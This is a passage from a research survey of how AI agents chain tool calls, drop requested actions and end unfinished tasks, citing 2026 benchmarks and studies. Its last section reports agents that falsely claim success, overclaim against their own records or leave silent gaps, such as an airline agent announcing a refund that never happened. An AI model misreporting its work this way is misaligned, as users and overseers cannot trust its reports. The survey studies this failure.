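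Kulkarni and colleagues also trained a model with a simpler reward, based only on format and the final answer, and tested it on DepthBench, their own benchmark of tasks with up to six calls. The model got 94% of the single-call tasks right but only 1% of the two-call tasks. Because it almost never completed a chain, it received little reward to learn from. With the full reward, accuracy was at least 90% for every number of calls.

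### The arithmetic of a chain

A simple calculation explains why long chains are hard even for a model that rarely makes mistakes. Suppose each link succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the chain fails if any link does. Two links both succeed with probability *p* × *p*, and a chain of *n* links succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ:

| Success per link | 2 links | 5 links | 10 links | 20 links |
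|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 98% | 96% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

If an agent gets each link right 98% of the time, it completes a chain of 10 links about 82% of the time and a chain of 20 about 67%. Halving the error rate per link, from 2% to 1%, lets it complete chains twice as long at the same rate. To complete 90% of 20-link chains, it must get each link right about 99.5% of the time.

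Real chains depart from this formula, partly because agents can repair their mistakes. If an agent notices and fixes a fraction *r* of its mistakes, the chance that a link ends up correct rises to *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. With *p* at 98% and half of the mistakes repaired, that chance is 99%, and the chance that all 20 links end up correct rises from 67% to 82%.

In Jin and colleagues' experiments, replanning after a failed check more than doubled the win rate on NESTFUL. Their harness, HEART, uses three copies of Qwen3-8B, one to plan the calls, one to fill in the arguments and one to check each result. If the checker rejects a result, it explains why and the planner tries again. With one example in the prompt, the win rate was 33% with no replanning, 49% with one round, 68% with two and 75% with three. Five rounds did no better than three. GPT-5.4 and the other large models seem to have had no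 such loop, so HEART's lead over them reflects the retries at least as much as the model.

An early mistake also makes later results wrong. If the first call in the poster task returns the wrong area, the next three results are wrong too, even if the model makes those calls perfectly. These later errors do not lower the chance of completing the chain, because it had already failed at the first call. But anyone who estimates *p* by counting wrong results will count four errors when the model made only one, and their forecast for longer chains will be too pessimistic. Repair is also harder, because when the agent eventually notices an odd answer, it has to trace the problem back through several calls that look fine.

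Some links are also harder than others, so a chain's length alone can be misleading. On DepthBench, GPT-5 was right on 90% of single-call tasks, from which the formula predicts 59% for five calls. GPT-5 actually got 95% at five calls and 60% at six. Kulkarni and colleagues mention that the six-call tasks combine branching and merging in ways the shorter tasks don't, which probably matters more than the extra call. The five- and six-call scores are also suspiciously round, so they may come from only a handful of tasks.

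### How scores fall as the graph grows

Most NESTFUL and DepthBench tasks have no more than half a dozen calls. *AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes much longer tasks. Each of its 270 escape-room-style puzzles is a graph whose 5 to 25 nodes are tools and items. A tool might decrypt a message, extract a file from an archive or find the shortest path through a network, and it often needs values that other tools have produced. Some tools and items stay hidden until the agent solves an earlier step. The agent succeeds only if it submits the correct final value.

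The researchers chose this setting so that a model couldn't rely on a familiar routine, as it might when booking a flight. People attempted the same puzzles with the same feedback. These are the percentages solved by people and by five of the sixteen models:

| | 5 nodes | 10 nodes | 15 nodes | 20 nodes | 25 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 95 | 85 | 82 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 83 | 80 | 71 | 60 |
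| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 83 | 83 | 60 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97 | 83 | 70 | 53 | 43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95 | 82 | 70 | 32 | not tested |
| MiniMax-M2 | 70 | 52 | 28 | 5 | not tested |

A high score on small graphs is a poor predictor of the score on large ones. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 beat Claude Opus 4.6 at 5 nodes but fell well behind it at 20. Gemini's score dropped sharply at 25 nodes, to 13%, but that is 4 of only 30 puzzles.

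Guo and colleagues also give the smallest number of calls that would solve an average puzzle of each size up to 20 nodes, which makes it possible to try the chain formula on real data. In the table below, the predictions use the success rate per call that would produce each model's score at 5 nodes:

| | 5 nodes | 10 nodes | 15 nodes | 20 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest calls needed | 9 | 18 | 28 | 37 |
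| Claude Opus 4.6, predicted | – | 81% | 72% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, actual | 90% | 83% | 80% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4, predicted | – | 93% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4, actual | 97% | 83% | 70% | 53% |

Claude did slightly better than the formula predicts and GPT-5.4 did much worse. Each starting score comes from 60 puzzles, so GPT-5.4's score on the small ones may have been high by chance. But even if its true score there were 90%, the formula would predict 65% at 20 nodes, well above what it achieved, so its reliability per call must have fallen as the puzzles grew.

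The run records suggest that the cause is agents calling tools before they have the results those tools need. Guo and colleagues found that, at 5 nodes, most models made under 9% of their calls to such tools too early. At 20 nodes, the share was 17% for Claude Opus 4.6, 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 45% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro.

They also checked whether the arguments in these calls came from the right earlier outputs. At 5 nodes, most models did so in 77% to 90% of calls. At 20 nodes, even the best two, Gemini and Claude, fell to 53% and 48%, and the weaker models were below 20%. The remaining calls were unchained lookups. Each repeat of a bad guess counts as another bad call, so the share of links that an agent never gets right is smaller than the share of bad calls.

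Agents repaired many of their errors, but doing so took many extra calls. At 20 nodes, Claude averaged 101 calls and GPT-5.4 averaged 214, against a minimum of 37. Repair was easier because the environment returned the name of the wrong parameter after each failed call. An email tool that accepts any address would not return an error for a wrong one.

Guo and colleagues argue that agents are weak at chaining calls rather than at making individual ones, citing the many nodes that agents solved in puzzles they failed. On 20-node puzzles, for example, MiniMax-M2 solved 43% of the nodes but only 5% of the puzzles. This is weak evidence, because the chain formula predicts the same pattern for any agent that makes occasional mistakes of any kind. The data on premature calls and wrong arguments support their conclusion much better.

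### Three ways to run a chain

An agent can make one call per turn, request all the calls at once, or write a script that makes them. The choice determines how a value gets from one call to the next:

| Method | How the value travels | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One call per turn | the model reads it and writes it again | the model copies the wrong value, and every link takes another turn |
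| All calls at once | it can't, unless the harness supports references | the model guesses the dependent arguments |
| A script | through a variable in the code | the model names a field wrongly, or the script carries on after a surprising result |

With one call per turn, each result is in the model's context before it generates the next step. This is the safest choice when a result might change the plan.

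Requesting calls together is faster but suits only independent calls, as GPT-4's Wi-Fi run in ToolSandbox showed. *Concurrency without Model Changes* (2026) describes the usual rule, under which calls from the same turn run at the same time and the model continues only when all the results are back. If the agent requests the directory lookup and the email to Sarah together, it has to fill in the recipient before the directory has returned one. When calls are grouped correctly, the request about Sarah takes five calls but only two turns, with the three lookups in the first and the email and booking in the second.

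A script, also known as programmatic tool calling, can express the dependency directly:

```
sarah  = find_contact("Sarah")
report = find_file("budget report")
send_email(to=sarah["email_address"], attachment=report)
```

The model never writes the address, so it can't mistype or invent it. However, it has to get the field name, "email_address", right before it has seen any output. If the directory returns two people called Sarah, this script has no instruction to stop and ask.

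### A test of scripts on chains

Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, compared scripts with separate calls on 14 models, released between November 2024 and July 2026. Part of the study was a chaining test, with 52 tasks that needed between 2 and 20 calls. These are the results for eight of the models:

| Model | Separate calls | Script |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.8% | 96.2% |
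| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.8% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 82.7% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.2% | 90.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1% | 40.4% |

Across all 14 models, scripts did better than separate calls on six, worse on seven, and the same on one. The averages are 85% for scripts and 88% for separate calls. GPT-4.1 accounts for scripts' lower average. It often wrote the characters "\n" where its script needed a real line break, so the script failed to run. Without GPT-4.1, the averages are nearly equal, at 89% for scripts and 87% for separate calls.

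Patel and colleagues are more positive about scripts. They state that all five Claude models did at least as well with scripts as with separate calls in all of these extra tests, but in their results for chains, Haiku 4.5 scored 15 points lower with scripts and Sonnet 4.5 scored 2 points lower. They also report that scripts lead by 18.8 points on chains of 12 or more calls. This is plausible, since a script saves the most turns there, but they give no breakdown, and only ten tasks had 13 or more calls. With 52 tasks, the margin of error for a single model is often around 10 points either way.

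Speed is a clearer advantage. Scripts took roughly half as long for most of the models, because the model writes once instead of once per link. (Scripts can also prevent the dropped calls that occur when a task needs dozens of them.)

The test's tools were also stubs, which do no work and simply return the arguments they receive. This is a more basic problem for studying whether a model carries results between calls. One task is to find the circumference of a circle with radius 7, and then the perimeter of a square whose side is that circumference. The script in the paper calls the circumference tool, ignores what it returns, computes `2 * math.pi * 7` separately and passes that number to the perimeter tool. The stub returned only the radius, so a script that passed on its output would have sent the wrong value and failed.

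So the test rewards a model for calculating the intermediate value itself, the last of the four breaks in the poster example. A model can calculate a circumference, but it can't calculate Sarah's address. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not transfer to tasks where a returned value affects later calls, and nearly all office tasks are of that kind. CallNavi has a related weakness. It includes 85 questions in which one call depends on another's result, but its main scoring method doesn't check the arguments that use that result, so a model can pass without carrying anything over.

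A fair test of scripts would use tools that return values the model can't predict, such as random IDs. Scripts might well do better on this test, since a variable passes on a value exactly.

### Planning the whole graph first

Scripts are one way of committing to a plan before seeing any results. LLMCompiler, which Kim and colleagues published in the same period as NESTFUL, did this without general-purpose code. A model listed all the tasks, with a placeholder such as "$1" wherever a task needed the output of task 1. A scheduler then started each task as soon as its inputs were ready and filled in the real values. Independent tasks ran in parallel, and the model did not have to copy any values. TinyAgent, from 2024, trained models small enough to run on a laptop to write such plans for Mac apps, including email, contacts and the calendar.

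Software can also check a written plan before running it. If the email's recipient is a literal address instead of a placeholder, and the user never gave that address, the harness can reject the plan. But a plan can't cover every possible result. If Sarah has no free time on Thursday, the booking step has no time slot to use.

The remedy is to let the model revise the plan. It can do so after every result, which is thorough but slow, or only when something looks wrong, as HEART does. Even the second approach uses more text. In a test of simulated customer service for shops, HEART used about 21,700 tokens per task, compared with about 7,200 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but HEART cost less because its model is so small.

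In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, Shahnovsky and Dror (2026) tested whether planning ahead helps. They ran two agents on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. Both agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The stepwise agent looked at the page and chose one action at a time. The other wrote a complete plan at the start and received it again at every step, with the current page.

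The stepwise agent completed 38.4% of the tasks and the planning agent 36.3%, a difference that could easily be chance on 812 tasks. Shahnovsky and Dror also recorded how a person would do each task. The stepwise agent carried out 82% of the person's steps, compared with 58% for the planning agent. It also got back on course after a detour slightly more often (36% of the time against 31%). The planning agent more often did what it had said it would do next (89% against 82%), but it took 20 steps on average, compared with 15 for the stepwise agent and 8 for a person.

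In one of the map tasks, the user wants to know how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The plan fills in the start and destination and clicks "Go", but never switches the map from driving to walking. A person would notice this setting on the page, but the planner had only the first page when it wrote the plan, and the setting appears later.

Shahnovsky and Dror recommend stepwise agents for pages that change or are hard to predict, such as a dashboard where a software update may take minutes and then fail. They recommend planning ahead for rigid procedures, such as approving a payment in a company's accounting system. The advice is sensible, but their experiment doesn't really support it. The planner did worse on content management systems, which they consider a good fit for planning. It did better on their copy of Reddit, a site they consider suited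 to stepwise agents.

The comparison also makes planning look better than a test of scripts would, because the planning agent saw every page and could depart from its plan. An agent that runs a fixed list of calls can't adjust in this way. Whether tool calls can safely be fixed in advance depends on whether a result can change which call comes next. Finding Sarah's address and sending her the report takes the same short chain of calls whoever the recipient is, so the agent can safely plan or script it. Booking the meeting may require different calls, because the calendar may show several free times or none. The agent should read that result before it acts, so a plan for the whole request should include a stop at that point.

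## Requests with several parts: actions that are never carried out

An agent can also fail to carry out an action that the user explicitly asks for, such as booking the meeting with Sarah. The omission is easy to overlook because the agent may do the rest of the work well and describe it in a polite reply.

### How a stated action gets lost

The simplest way for an agent to leave an action undone is to finish one part of the request and reply, which ends the run. Just after an agent emails the budget report, the confirmation is at the end of its prompt, while the request to book a meeting is several messages back.

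A misread condition can have the same effect. Suppose the user wants half an hour with Sarah only if they haven't met in the past week, and their last meeting was nine days ago. If the agent searches the past two weeks and counts that meeting, it will decide not to book a new one. Its reply will sound sensible, and only someone who checks the date will notice the mistake.

An agent can also leave a request unfinished when a search tool returns incomplete results. If the user wants every email from a customer deleted and the tool returns only the first few matches, the agent may delete those and stop, as has happened on WorkBench.

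Sometimes a run ends before the agent takes the last action. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?*, tested two older models, GPT-4o and o4-mini, on 75 everyday tasks in Android apps. When the agent had to make a call, hang up and then send a message, it often failed to press the send button. Zhang and colleagues think the model was unsure whether it had finished. But they also stopped every run after ten steps, and many of these runs hit that limit.

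Finally, the agent may make no call at all and answer the request with a message, perhaps a question or a promise to help.

### Police but no food

*HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes the record of an agent that dropped half of a request. The benchmark is based on Indiana's 211 directory, which people use to find local help with housing, food, bills and other needs. The agent talks to a simulated user, searches a database of 3,971 services, and ends the conversation with a call that recommends one or more of them.

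In this case the user asked for help with public safety and food. The agent, which ran on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, replied that it could help with both and asked where the user lived. The user gave a ZIP code. When the agent asked about preferences, the user said that the public safety service had to be open 24 hours a day and that Thursday between 5 and 6 p.m. would suit for food. A correct run had three calls left:

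1. Search for public safety services in that ZIP code that are open 24 hours a day.
2. Search for food assistance there on Thursday from 5 to 6 p.m.
3. Recommend one service from each search.

The agent made the first search, found a police department and recommended it, but never searched for food. The recommendation ended the conversation, so the user had no chance to point out the omission.

The agent had named both needs in its messages, so it had not simply misread the request. Its instructions may have contributed to the error. They told it to search for each need separately and return one service for each, but another line said that once a search finds a match, "the next assistant action should be final_recommendation". An agent that followed this line literally would stop after finding the police department.

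The case doesn't show how often agents drop a need, and the overall scores suggest that having two needs is not the main difficulty. Li and colleagues ran seven models on 240 conversations, half of them with one need and half with two. A run counts as correct only if the agent recommends exactly the right services. If the two needs were independent and each as hard as a single need, the chain formula would apply, and the score for two needs would be the square of the score for one:

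| Model | One need | Two needs, predicted | Two needs, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 68% | 47% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 41% | 64% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 64% | 41% | 59% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64% | 41% | 50% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59% | 35% | 32% |

Most of these models did much better than the formula predicts, partly because some conversations are hard as a whole. GPT-5.4 was right 81% of the time with cooperative users but 19% with users who contradicted themselves. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, whose score fell by almost half when there was a second need.

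### The same request in different words

In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) kept each task the same and changed only how the user phrased it. They used three benchmarks: the 50 conversations in the hard set of ToolTalk, which tests agents on conversations that need tools; the 90 email tasks in WorkBench; and EnronQA. EnronQA involves no actions. The model answers a question about emails that a search system retrieves from a real archive.

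GPT-5.4-mini rewrote every request in ten styles. Four were plain rewordings that served as controls, such as a direct version and a calm one. The other six changed the style noticeably. For example, indirect requests only hinted at what the user wanted, such as by mentioning a wish or something the user didn't know. Formal requests used complete sentences and courteous phrases, with no contractions. A separate program applied grammatical rules to produce versions in four varieties of English.

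Each rewording had to pass several checks. A program confirmed that it kept every number from the original. GPT-5.4 then judged whether it still asked for the same thing, whether it had the intended style and, for some styles, whether a real person might have typed it. Two of the researchers also labelled 120 rewordings. They agreed on whether the meaning was the same in every case, and on style and naturalness in about four in five.

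The main results are for GPT-5.6-Terra, which attempted each agent task three times in each wording. The first row of the table gives its scores with the original wording, in percent, and the others give the change in points:

| Wording | ToolTalk | WorkBench email | EnronQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.7 | 90.7 | 92.8 |
| Indirect | −22.4 | −10.7 | −3.2 |
| Formal | −13.9 | −12.2 | −1.0 |
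| Casual | −4.0 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Verbose | −4.7 | −1.9 | −3.0 |
| Emotional | −8.7 | −8.5 | +0.5 |
| Ungrammatical | −9.3 | −4.1 | −1.8 |
| Direct (control) | −2.0 | −2.6 | +0.3 |
| Concise (control) | −9.0 | +4.1 | 0.0 |

Indirect wording lowered all three scores. Formal wording lowered both agent scores but had no clear effect on EnronQA, and casual wording had no clear effect anywhere. Indirect and formal wording lowered the agent scores by too much for chance to be a plausible explanation. The smaller changes are less certain, because Chen and colleagues made dozens of comparisons without correcting for their number. Even the concise wording, which was one of the controls, lowered the ToolTalk score by 9 points.

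In tests of two other models on ToolTalk, indirect wording lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by 19.7 points and Kimi K2.6's by 14.3. Formal wording lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by 16.7 points and Kimi K2.6's by 3.5, but the 3.5-point drop could be due to chance.

Effects differed between varieties of English. Indian English lowered GPT-5.6-Terra's score by 14.7 points on ToolTalk but only 1.9 on WorkBench, and Black South African English barely changed either score. The program applied the dialect features as densely as it could, so real users would probably see smaller effects.

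### Omissions or wrong actions?

An agent might score lower because it leaves out required calls or because it makes wrong ones. Chen and colleagues measured the two separately on ToolTalk. The share of required calls that the agent made fell by 11.3 points under indirect wording and by 10.3 under formal wording. The rate of incorrect calls rose by 3.0 points under indirect wording and fell by 1.9 under formal wording, and both changes could be chance. If the agent had misunderstood the requests and done something else instead, the rate of incorrect calls should have risen clearly. (Scores for whole conversations fell further than the share of required calls, because one missing call is enough to fail a conversation.)

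The WorkBench results under formal wording show the same pattern. The number of runs with no tool call rose from 1 of 270 (0.4%) to 33 (12.2%). The share with unwanted side effects fell from 8.9% to 4.8%, partly because an agent that makes no calls can't cause side effects such as emailing the wrong person.

The number of correct runs also fell by 33, from 245 to 212. The runs without calls may not account for the whole loss, because such a run passes if the correct outcome is no change to the databases.

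The evidence of omission is weaker for indirect wording on WorkBench. The agent made at least one call in all but 4 of 270 runs. Chen and colleagues point to a drop of 8.4 points in a score for how closely the agent's calls match the expected ones. But that score fell even more under casual wording, by 14.8 points, while accuracy hardly changed, so a drop in the score is weak evidence that the agent left out anything that mattered.

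### Why would politeness stop an agent from acting?

Chen and colleagues suggest that the agent does less when the wording hides the main request. "Delete the email" has the action as its main verb, while "I would be grateful if you could delete the email" moves it into a subordinate clause. They analysed the grammar of every rewording with software. On WorkBench, the original verb was still the main verb in 31.1% of the direct versions, 15.5% of the formal ones and 4.7% of the indirect ones.

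Moving the verb can't be the only cause. The verbose versions kept the original main verb only 14.4% of the time, slightly less often than the formal versions, yet they lowered scores by just 1.9 points.

The rewording prompts may have contributed. The prompts Chen and colleagues published are written for questions about an email, and the formal one recommends openings such as "Could you please confirm" and "I wanted to check". If they used the same prompts for WorkBench, an instruction to delete an email could have ended up sounding like a question about it, and a model might reasonably have answered with a message instead of a tool call. This would also explain why formal wording did no harm on EnronQA, where every request was already a question. This is only a guess, but reading the 33 runs without tool calls should settle it.

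The indirect results on WorkBench have another weakness. Only 64 of the 90 indirect rewordings passed the checks, mostly because the hints often did not make clear which email the user meant. The reported results still cover all 90 tasks, and it is unclear which wording the agent received for the other 26. If it received the rejected rewordings, some of its failures were reasonable. If it received the original wording, the true effect of indirect wording is probably larger than 10.7 points.

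EnronQA offers some evidence that requests with several parts are more sensitive to wording. Chen and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-5.6-Terra had answered correctly in their original wording. The six noticeable style changes made the answer wrong in 4.1% of cases when the question asked for two or more things, and in 1.6% when the question was simple. They did not test a remedy. Stating each action in a plain sentence seems a sensible precaution, though users shouldn't have to write bluntly to have their requests carried out.

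### How often models skip a single call

The rewording study shows that omissions increase under some conditions. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measures how often they occur in a much simpler setting, where each task is one question. Of its 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, 750 require a tool and the other 250 should be answered directly.

The tasks that need a tool contain a trap. The tool returns an invented value that differs from the one a model is likely to remember, such as an unexpected share price. If the answer contains the remembered value instead, the model has not used the tool's result. Soni gives each failure in tool use one of four labels:

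- **Tool-Skip:** the model needed a tool but made no valid call.
- **Result-Ignore:** it called the tool but did not use the result.
- **Output-Fabrication:** it called the tool and then added invented details to the result.
- **Unnecessary-Tool-Use:** it called a tool for a question it should have answered directly.

A program and two LLM judges label every run, and the majority decides. The best of the 19 models, Grok-4.3, used the tool correctly in 86.33% of the tasks that needed one. These are the results for seven models, in percent:

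| Model | Correct use | Skipped | Ignored result | Invented details | Unnecessary calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
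| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

The last column is the share of the 250 direct questions, while the others refer to the 750 tasks that need a tool.

Skipping is the most common failure for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. The rate ranges from 11.8% for Grok-4.3 to 28.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, with a median of 19%.

Qwen3.6-27B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4-Mini have almost the same overall score but fail in different ways. Qwen nearly always used the result when it made a call, so almost all of its failures were skipped calls. GPT-5.4-Mini skipped fewer calls but left more results unused. A developer using Qwen would gain most from checking that the call happened, while one using GPT-5.4-Mini would also need to compare the answer with what the tool returned.

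The Llama models called tools readily but still skipped some calls that were needed. Llama-3.1-8B called a tool for 98% of the questions that didn't need one, yet made no valid call in 21% of the tasks that did. Some of these may be attempts in the wrong format, since the label covers any run without a valid call. Soni also capped each output at 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off some reasoning models before they made the call.

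Two other models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, made no valid calls on the tasks that required tool calls, and Soni left them out of the ranking. Some of their answers still named a tool as the source and gave plausible figures. The harness may have failed to recognise mistral-7b's calls.

These rates don't apply directly to requests such as booking a meeting. A model that skips a price lookup can still give a number from memory, but it can't create a calendar event without a call. Soni also acknowledges that the tasks don't cover chains of calls. But the figures show that models from 2026 still leave out calls when a task needs only one.

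### Requests that need dozens of calls

A user might ask an agent to send a separate invitation to each of 80 people. The tool calls are independent, so the agent can request them all at once. Patel and colleagues tested models on 32 such tasks, which needed between 7 and 48 calls each, and counted a task as correct only if the model made every call.

Most of the 14 models tested scored 100% with ordinary structured calls. GPT-5 scored 71.9% and was less accurate when a task needed more than 13 calls. It scored 96.9% with scripts.

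They then gave Claude Sonnet 5 a few larger tasks to find out where it would begin to drop calls:

| Calls needed | Structured calls | Script |
|---|---|---|
| up to 70 | 100% | not reported |
| 72 | 75% | 100% |
| 100 | 0% | 100% |

The 0% score means that the model never made all 100 calls, though it may have made most of them. The sample is also tiny. A score of 75% could be three tasks out of four, so the threshold of 70 to 72 calls is approximate.

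GPT-5.6-Sol made all the calls at every size up to 100, so the drop does not come from a general limit on structured calls. Patel and colleagues suspect that it comes from the way Anthropic's models write out parallel calls. A cap on output length could also cause such a sudden drop. The paper's token counts imply that each extra call adds about 85 tokens, so 100 calls would take more than 8,000.

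Scripts avoid the problem because a loop is the same length whether it runs 10 times or 100. The model may still have to type out the 80 names, but if they come from a search, the script can loop over the results directly. With structured calls, a developer can have the agent work in batches of 20 or so and let the harness count them. Few office requests need 70 calls, so this threshold can't explain why an agent would omit the second of two actions.

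A correct answer can also hide missing calls. In some of the tests, models had to look up the populations of many countries and name the largest. Several named the right countries from memory without making the lookups.

### Do models register that they need a tool?

Nobody has shown why agents drop actions that the user has stated. The model may register what it has to do but fail to turn this into a tool call. Researchers have tested a version of this idea by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether the model needs a tool. The probe makes this prediction from the model's hidden states, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

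Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) applied this method to four small open models in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They had each model answer every question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for that model on that question if any of the ten answers was wrong. Then they offered the model a calculator for arithmetic or a search tool for factual questions.

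The models often failed to call a tool they needed. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B left out 24% of the necessary calls, and the other three models left out 70% to 75%. On factual questions, all four left out 57% to 74%. These figures partly reflect the strict definition of a necessary call, which includes cases where there is some reason to skip the calculator because the model is right nine times out of ten without it.

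The probes could often predict whether a tool was necessary, although less well for factual questions than for arithmetic. The mismatches included needless calls as well as missing ones. In most of them, the internal signal was correct but the model's action did not match it. In the models' last layers, the pattern that predicted the need for a tool was almost unrelated to the one that predicted a call.

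Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found an even clearer signal in six open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Between 89% and 96% of the time, their probes scored a task that needed a tool higher than one that didn't.

They also saw models state an intention without acting on it. When they asked Llama-3.3-70B to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting, it wrote that it would call one but didn't produce a valid call, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%. This resembles omitting a stated action more closely than anything a probe can show, though the problem may have been the format of the calls.

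The word "know" in Sun and colleagues' title overstates the evidence. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information about whether a tool is needed, which could be as simple as the size of the numbers in a sum. It doesn't show that the model uses that information. Both studies also concern whether the model can manage without a tool, a judgement it doesn't need to make when a user says "book half an hour with Sarah". A more relevant test would probe the model just before its final reply, to see whether the hidden states differ when an action is still outstanding.

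By default, the models in Sun and colleagues' study called tools too often. Developers who try to correct this can cause omissions. When the prompt described tools as expensive and asked the model to use them sparingly, most models also dropped calls they needed. For each call it dropped, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost about 2.5 times as much accuracy on hard tasks as on easy ones.

Sun and colleagues get better results by using the probe to choose how the reply begins. If the probe detects that a tool is needed, the reply starts with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question", and the model continues from there. This removed 38% of all calls and lowered accuracy by 1.7%. They designed the method to prevent needless calls, but a similar one might help with missing calls.

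### Training on single calls

Models may also stop early because most of their training examples end after one call. There is good evidence that training data affects how many calls a model makes. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) compares models trained on three datasets, using 200 BFCL requests that need several calls. The model trained on ToolACE made the wrong number of calls, usually too few, on 36% of the requests, compared with 10% for the model trained on the paper's own dataset and 5.5% for the model trained on APIGen. The comparison doesn't show which feature of the data made the difference.

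Examples with several turns are rare in some datasets, making up only about 2.5% of one training set and 1.1% of another, according to *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026). This scarcity may not be the main problem, because when the researchers trained a model on multi-turn examples, its score on multi-turn tasks did not improve. They trained each version only once, and they suggest that the quality of the examples may matter more than the number.

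This result may not apply to the request about Sarah, which is a single message that needs several rounds of calls. A multi-turn example has several user messages, and the agent may need only one call for each. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, reports that examples with many rounds of calls per request were harder to generate than examples with many user messages. So the examples that would best teach a model to continue until it has booked the meeting may also be the hardest to produce.

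## False reports of success: how common they are and what they look like

An agent that sent an email but failed to book the meeting with Sarah can admit the failure, claim that it booked the meeting, or mention only the email. Several studies from 2026 count how often agents end an unfinished task in each of these ways.

### Four ways to end an unfinished task

The first three of these examples come from recorded runs, and the last is invented:

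- In one honest failure, a customer-service agent wrote, "I'm unable to process this refund as it requires manual approval," and offered to transfer the customer to a human.
- In a false success, the final state contradicts the agent's claim. An airline agent announced an updated reservation and a refund of $686, and the database had no record of either.
- In an overclaim, the agent's own record contradicts its report. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, gives a case from GPT-5.6 Sol. The model reported that its final program produced the required output in both test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.
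- With an undisclosed gap, the agent leaves part of the work undone and doesn't mention it. Suppose an agent has 100 files to review, opens 80 of them and delivers its findings without a word about the other 20.

A report with an undisclosed gap may contain no false statements. Whether it misleads anyone depends on what the user expected, so this type is the hardest of the four to count.

Admissions of failure seem much more reliable than claims of success. In the *AgentSWE* runs, the record contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion.

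Real cases don't always fit one category. *Beyond Perfect APIs* describes an agent that was asked to text the last person who had messaged the user. It requested ten messages and got an error suggesting that only recent history was available, so a smaller request might have worked. Instead, the agent texted John Hill, the first person in the contact list, and reported that the message to him "was delivered successfully".

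The benchmark's creators call this a false success, and the agent didn't do what the user asked. But its report named John Hill, and the agent did make the tool call that texted him, so this is not a clear overclaim. The user would spot the mistake only if they remembered who wrote last, and having forgotten is a good reason to phrase the request that way.

### Failed runs in simulated customer service

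In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Laksh Advani analysed 9,876 runs on tau2-bench. One language model plays a customer, and the agent being tested works for an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. The agent talks to the customer and uses tools to read and change the company's database. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change anything. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that the customer also has tools in the telecom tasks because technical support often requires both sides to work on the problem.

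The runs came from the benchmark's public leaderboard and covered eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these runs, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failed runs by searching each closing message for phrases that signal completion, such as "successfully", "has been" or "all set", and phrases that signal a failure or a handover, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". A failed run counts as a false success if its closing message contains only completion phrases, an honest failure if it contains only failure or handover phrases, and ambiguous if it contains both or neither.

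| | All runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| Total | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

The last three columns are shares of failed runs, so they don't give the chance that an agent will mislead a customer. The 616 false successes were 36% of failures but only 6% of all runs. In airline and retail, they were about 10% of runs.

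About 12% of the messages telling airline and retail customers that everything was done were false, assuming every successful run ended with such a message.

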